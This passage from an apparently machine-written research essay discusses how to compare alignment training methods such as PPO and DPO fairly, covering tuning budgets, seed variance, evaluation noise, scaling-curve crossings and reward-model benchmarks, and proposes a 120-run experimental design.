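| 20 | 60.0 | 63.2 |
| 50 | 60.0 | 64.9 |

A paper that tried five settings would recommend method A, while one that tried 20 would recommend method B. Each recommendation could be right for readers who can try as many settings as that paper did.

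The budget can also be measured in hours of computation. Dodge and colleagues compared three ways of giving a classifier information about words. Simple word vectors did best with under two hours. Between about six hours and a day, the best choice was ELMo, an early pretrained language model, with its weights unchanged. With ten days, fine-tuning ELMo was better. An earlier paper had recommended leaving ELMo's weights alone, which was good advice only for the middle budget.

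Tang, Lee and colleagues proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) that the formula gives a biased estimate, usually too low, and found that the usual confidence intervals around it were poor. They derived an unbiased alternative. Dodge and colleagues replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) that biased estimators led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models was better. The bias is largest when $n$ is close to the number of settings tried, so researchers can avoid most of it by not extending the curve that far.

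In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues ran a much larger test on generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators that learn by trying to fool a second network. They tried 100 settings for each of seven types of GAN on four datasets, then retrained the best version of each with 50 seeds. They scored the images by their distance from real ones, so lower is better. WGAN did better than its variant WGAN GP on handwritten digits (6.7 against 20.3) but worse on celebrity faces (41.3 against 30.0). With so many seeds, noise can't explain this reversal.

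Lucic and colleagues found that no type of GAN led on every dataset, and that a worse type could beat a better one if it had a larger tuning budget. The settings recommended by each method's inventors were often not good enough, which is a reason not to rely on published defaults when comparing alignment techniques.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) studied how many tuning settings are enough to compare algorithms on control tasks, using up to 200 per algorithm and dataset. On tasks with continuous actions, the best score levelled off well before the order of the algorithms settled. A researcher who stops tuning when scores stop improving may therefore stop too early to rank the methods. The paper recommends 25 to 50 settings as a compromise, though language models may need a different number.

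Methods can take different amounts of effort to tune even when each is tried with the same number of settings. Good settings are harder to find for a method with many hyperparameters, but Lucic and colleagues accept this as fair because users face the same difficulty. Training time also varies. GRPO took about six times as long as SFT in Li's experiments, so 25 settings of GRPO would take about as long as 150 of SFT. Researchers can show both comparisons by plotting the expected best score once against the number of settings and once against GPU-hours.

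### Testing a model again is different from training it again

Published comparisons also differ in how they test the finished models. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested published maths models with the same software and hardware. One of their benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. On such small benchmarks, changing only the random seed used to generate answers could shift a model's score by 5 to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, shifted scores by up to 15 points, and switching to another computing cluster shifted them by up to 8.

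Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend using at least ten evaluation seeds on small benchmarks and tuning the temperature separately for each model. Under these conditions, most of the gains from reinforcement learning on a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters disappeared. Open-RS1 scored 28.9% on AIME 2024 and the starting model scored 28.7%, although the original Open-RS report described gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks. DeepScaleR, however, improved to 37.0%, and on AIME 2025 it scored 30.3% compared with the starting model's 22.3%.

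They also conclude that SFT generalises better than reinforcement learning, but the evidence for this is weaker because different teams had trained the models on different data. The SFT models had learned from solutions written by much stronger models, which could explain their advantage.

Evaluating a model with ten seeds doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with different seeds and found that this variation was about twice as large as the sampling error that papers usually report. Many papers still don't measure variation between training runs. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, used one training seed for its main comparisons because of the cost, so its confidence intervals cover only the choice of test prompts.

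The number of training seeds needed depends on how much the runs vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of $\Delta$ points at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

$$n = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, puts the number at 16 for a lead of 5 points and about 100 for a lead of 2. These figures imply that $\sigma$ was about 5 points in its experiments.

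In other experiments, three runs per method are enough. *PolicyLong* (2026) compared two ways of preparing training data for long documents and found a lead of 1.67 points with three seeds per method ($p \approx 0.004$). The paper paired the runs by seed, which can remove random variation shared by both methods. But the result was clear mainly because the standard deviation between runs ($\sigma$) was at most 0.16 points, so an unpaired test would have found the lead too. Estimating $\sigma$ from a few pilot runs is therefore a better way to choose the number of seeds than following a fixed rule.

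### Fitting curves and finding where they cross

Comparing methods at a single dataset size or compute budget can't show whether their ranking is about to change. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) compares two pretraining methods for models that connect images with text. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and MaMMUT also learns to write the captions.

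They trained models of up to 15 configurations on between 1.28 million and 3 billion samples, and tuned the batch size and learning rate along the way. They then took the lowest error that each method achieved at each level of compute $C$ and fitted the curve

$$L(C) = A\,(C+B)^{-\alpha} + E$$

$E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the error falls, and $B$ flattens the curve at very low compute, where a model is little better than guessing. The fit was tested by leaving out the runs that used the most compute and checking how well a curve fitted to the smaller runs predicted them.

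On every task, CLIP had lower error at small compute budgets and MaMMUT had lower error at large ones, but the budget at which their error curves crossed depended on the task. For object recognition and image retrieval, the curves crossed between $10^{10}$ and $10^{11}$ GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations) with each of three training datasets. For segmentation, which assigns each part of an image to an object, they crossed near $10^9$ GFLOPs.

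The method also forecast the accuracy of larger models. For a CLIP model trained on 12.8 billion samples, the curve predicted 79.6% accuracy on ImageNet (95% interval 78.8% to 80.4%). An existing model of this kind had scored 79.2%. For MaMMUT, the forecast was 82.0% (interval 81.5% to 82.6%), but the model that Nezhurina and colleagues trained scored 80.3%.

They attribute the miss to repeated data, since the run went through 1.4 billion samples about nine times and the forecast assumed fresh ones. But the CLIP model repeated its data just as often and still landed within its interval. The forecast got the order right but predicted a lead of 2.4 points, when the actual lead was 1.1. An interval like this covers uncertainty about the curve's parameters, but not a change in training conditions or a curve of the wrong shape. The S-shaped fits to reinforcement learning runs had the same problem.

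The crossing point needs its own uncertainty interval. One way to get it is to resample the runs at random, refit both curves and record where they cross, then repeat this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the recorded crossing points gives the interval. If many of the refits produce no crossing, the reversal itself is in doubt.

### How often do small runs pick the right winner?

Fitting curves takes many runs. A simpler approach is to compare everything at one small size and assume the order holds at larger sizes. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this for the choice of pretraining data in *DataDecide*. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 collections of text, with three seeds each. For each pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better model at 1 billion parameters.

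The better of two options at 150 million parameters was also better at large scale in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight ways of fitting curves across several sizes did no better for the same compute. A curve can in principle predict that the ranking will reverse at a larger scale, which results from a single size can't do, but fitting one also adds error. Here the two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out.

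Magnusson and colleagues often saw the trends cross but found it hard to distinguish real crossings from noise. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation of scores between seeds could reach 2 points on most tasks. Some of the wrong predictions were probably about collections that were nearly equal, where choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

The 80% figure may not hold for alignment techniques. Magnusson and colleagues varied only the pretraining data, whereas the value of an alignment technique can depend on what the model can already do. For example, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Nobody has done a similar study comparing alignment techniques across many model sizes.

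Changing the measure made some small runs more informative. On two coding benchmarks, small models solved so few problems that their scores were almost useless for predicting which collection of training data was better. Magnusson and colleagues could predict this about 80% of the time when they instead measured the probability that a model gave to the correct solution. The same change didn't help on two maths benchmarks. Using this measure is also riskier for alignment, because preference training can improve the probabilities of given responses while making the model's own responses worse.

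### Ranking accuracy can rise while responses get worse

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) compared ranking accuracy with win rate during DPO training. Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other. The win rate was measured on the policy's own responses, with GPT-4 as the judge.

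In one study, Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters were trained on HH-RLHF. Ranking accuracy and win rate both rose early in training, while the policy was close to the reference model. As the policy's weights moved farther away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still falling then, so the usual check for overfitting wouldn't have caught the problem. The result comes from one dataset, and the win rates from 500 responses, but it agrees with the earlier evidence that DPO can shift probability to responses that nobody compared.

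Ranking accuracy also depends heavily on the starting model. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response 22,000 times the probability of the preferred one, which can happen with long responses because small differences per token multiply. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's loss on that pair starts at 0.69 and has to fall to 0.31 before the model ranks the two responses correctly. In one of the Pythia runs, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs by the time the validation loss was lowest. If two methods start from different SFT models, their ranking accuracies may mostly reflect that difference.

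Comparing two policies after the same number of training steps can be misleading, since one may have moved much farther from the reference model than the other. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this problem on film reviews by plotting reward against KL divergence from the reference model. Researchers could plot win rates against KL divergence in the same way, by judging responses from several checkpoints of each method.

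### Benchmarks for reward models predict reranking better than PPO

RLHF and reranking both need a scorer, and testing scorers on a benchmark takes much less compute than training a policy with each. The benchmark in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one good response out of four. To check how well benchmark scores predict reranking performance, the team used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses per prompt. The scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results.

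Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO, using 17 of the reward models they had benchmarked. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results. But reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies if they were built on the same model family as the policy and trained on similar prompts. When they weren't, even the highest-scoring ones often failed to improve the policy. They found the same difference between reranking and PPO on other benchmarks.

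A reward model's errors on unusual responses may matter more in PPO than in reranking, because PPO changes the policy's responses. A benchmark made of ordinary responses won't reveal those errors.

Other tests mostly agree, though benchmarks designed for one purpose can do better:

- *ToolRM* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.84 between its benchmark for calling software tools and the results of reranking 32 responses. It didn't test reinforcement learning.
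- *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with GRPO and 17 reward models. Scores on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, and scores on the paper's own cultural benchmark explained more than 60%.
- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, of 0.26 with reranking and 0.37 with PPO for its own benchmark, higher than for two others. But all the Spearman correlations it reports are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that it compared only six reward models. With six, even a correlation of 0.8 would not be significant.
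- *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons. Their accuracy had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the results of RLHF. A score that also required sound reasons reached 0.95 on one dataset. On that dataset, all the models' accuracies lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a low correlation more likely.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives another reason why a scorer's accuracy is only weakly linked to performance after reinforcement learning. Accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, but some errors barely affect training and a few help it. Weighting errors by their likely harm usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. For now, a benchmark can help choose a scorer for reranking, but comparing RLHF with another technique requires training the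 policy.

### A design with 120 runs

A study could test whether the ranking of PPO and DPO changes as data grows by training both on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 preference pairs, using models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, in two domains such as dialogue and maths. Running each combination with five seeds would take $2\times3\times2\times2\times5 = 120$ runs. At each model size, both methods would start from the same SFT model and update all the weights. Each seed would also select a different subset of the pairs, because a learning curve is an average over training sets.

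The size of the difference this design can detect depends on the standard deviation, $\sigma$. The table gives the true difference, in points, that the design would have an 80% chance of detecting. A standard deviation of 2 points is close to what Li found for DPO, and *What Broke & Why* implies a value of 5.

| Comparison | $\sigma = 2$ | $\sigma = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lead at one data size, model size and domain | 3.6 | 9 |
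| The same, corrected for making 12 such comparisons | 4.8 | 12 |
| Lead at one data size, averaged over models and domains | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Change in the lead between two data sizes, for one model and domain | 5.1 | 13 |

Establishing a reversal requires a clear lead for PPO at one data size and for DPO at another. A change in the gap between them isn't enough. If $\sigma$ is 2 and the true leads are 3.6 points in each direction, the experiment would detect both only 64% of the time. For an 80% chance, the leads must each be about 4.1 points. Averaging over models and domains makes smaller leads detectable, but it could hide a reversal that occurs in dialogue and not in maths.

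Suppose that, for one model and domain, PPO leads DPO by 4 points at 1,000 pairs, the two tie at 10,000, and DPO leads by 4 at 100,000. If the lead changes steadily with the logarithm of the dataset size, the estimated point where the ranking reverses is 10,000 pairs, with a 95% interval from roughly 4,000 to 25,000. This experiment would show that the ranking reverses, but only roughly where. It also couldn't support forecasts beyond 100,000 pairs, because a curve with three parameters will normally fit three points exactly, leaving no data to test it.

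More seeds don't make up for a small benchmark. The figures in the table describe leads on one fixed set of questions, and the methods might rank differently on another 30. Each domain needs a test with at least about a thousand questions, scored in a way that doesn't depend on the answer's format. Researchers should also check that changing the seed changes the model, which it didn't in Li's code because of a bug.

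Trying 25 settings for each method in each of the 12 conditions would take 600 runs and five times the compute of the main experiment. But if the compute for a run is proportional to the number of pairs, the runs with 100,000 pairs account for 90% of the total. Researchers could try all 25 settings at the two smaller sizes and only five at the largest, close to the values predicted by the trend at the smaller sizes. Tuning would then take 1.4 times the compute of the main experiment. The final runs should use new seeds, because the best of 25 tuning runs probably scored well partly by luck.

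### What to cut when money is short

Since the question is about data, the second domain can be dropped first, which halves the number of runs. Dropping one model size as well leaves 30 runs. The result then applies to only one model and one domain, but the comparison across data sizes stays about as precise. If the question were about model size, it would make more sense to keep both models and test fewer data sizes.

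Dropping the middle data size removes a third of the runs but only 9% of the compute. Going from five seeds to three cuts compute by 40% and raises the smallest detectable lead from 3.6 points to about 4.7 when $\sigma$ is 2. With a single seed, it would be about 8 points, and the researchers would have to take $\sigma$ from another experiment.

Equal tuning is a poor place to save. If one method runs with bad settings, extra seeds only measure the wrong difference more precisely.

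### Can anyone afford this at the frontier?

The longest run by Khatri and colleagues took about 100,000 GPU-hours, so 120 runs like it would take about 12 million. *DataDecide* used about 820,000 GPU-hours even though its largest models had only 1 billion parameters. Nezhurina and colleagues concede that their method takes too much compute to test many factors at once, and Hochlehnert and colleagues cite work suggesting that reliable benchmarks for reinforcement learning are computationally infeasible. A developer might reasonably prefer to spend the money on one better model.

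However, most of the grid doesn't have to run at frontier scale. Li completed about 240 runs on limited hardware, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Nezhurina and colleagues cut their compute by 98% by keeping the learning rate constant, so that one long run per model could supply the results for every smaller amount of data. The curves still crossed in the same range as before. This might work for DPO, but nobody seems to have checked whether it preserves the ranking of alignment techniques.

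Small experiments could narrow the choice to two or three methods to test on the largest model. They would also show how the gap between methods changes with model size, so a developer could avoid discarding a method that performs worse on small models but catches up as size increases. Lourie and colleagues found that the small runs need thorough tuning for this.

The objection still holds for methods that overtake others only at sizes beyond the largest in the grid. If the *DataDecide* figure carried over to alignment, a small-scale comparison of two methods would pick the wrong one about a fifth of the time. That is a good reason to run both finalists at full size when the choice affects safety. Two runs can't establish a small lead, but they can reveal a large one or a failure that never appeared on the smaller models, such as GSPO's repeated collapse on Scout.

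Some of the improvements take little extra work. Dodge and colleagues' curves use tuning runs that researchers have already done, yet none of the 50 language-processing papers they checked from 2018 reported everything they recommend. A developer with only one run per method can still publish the number of settings tried, the compute used and each model's answers to individual questions, which others need for a paired test.
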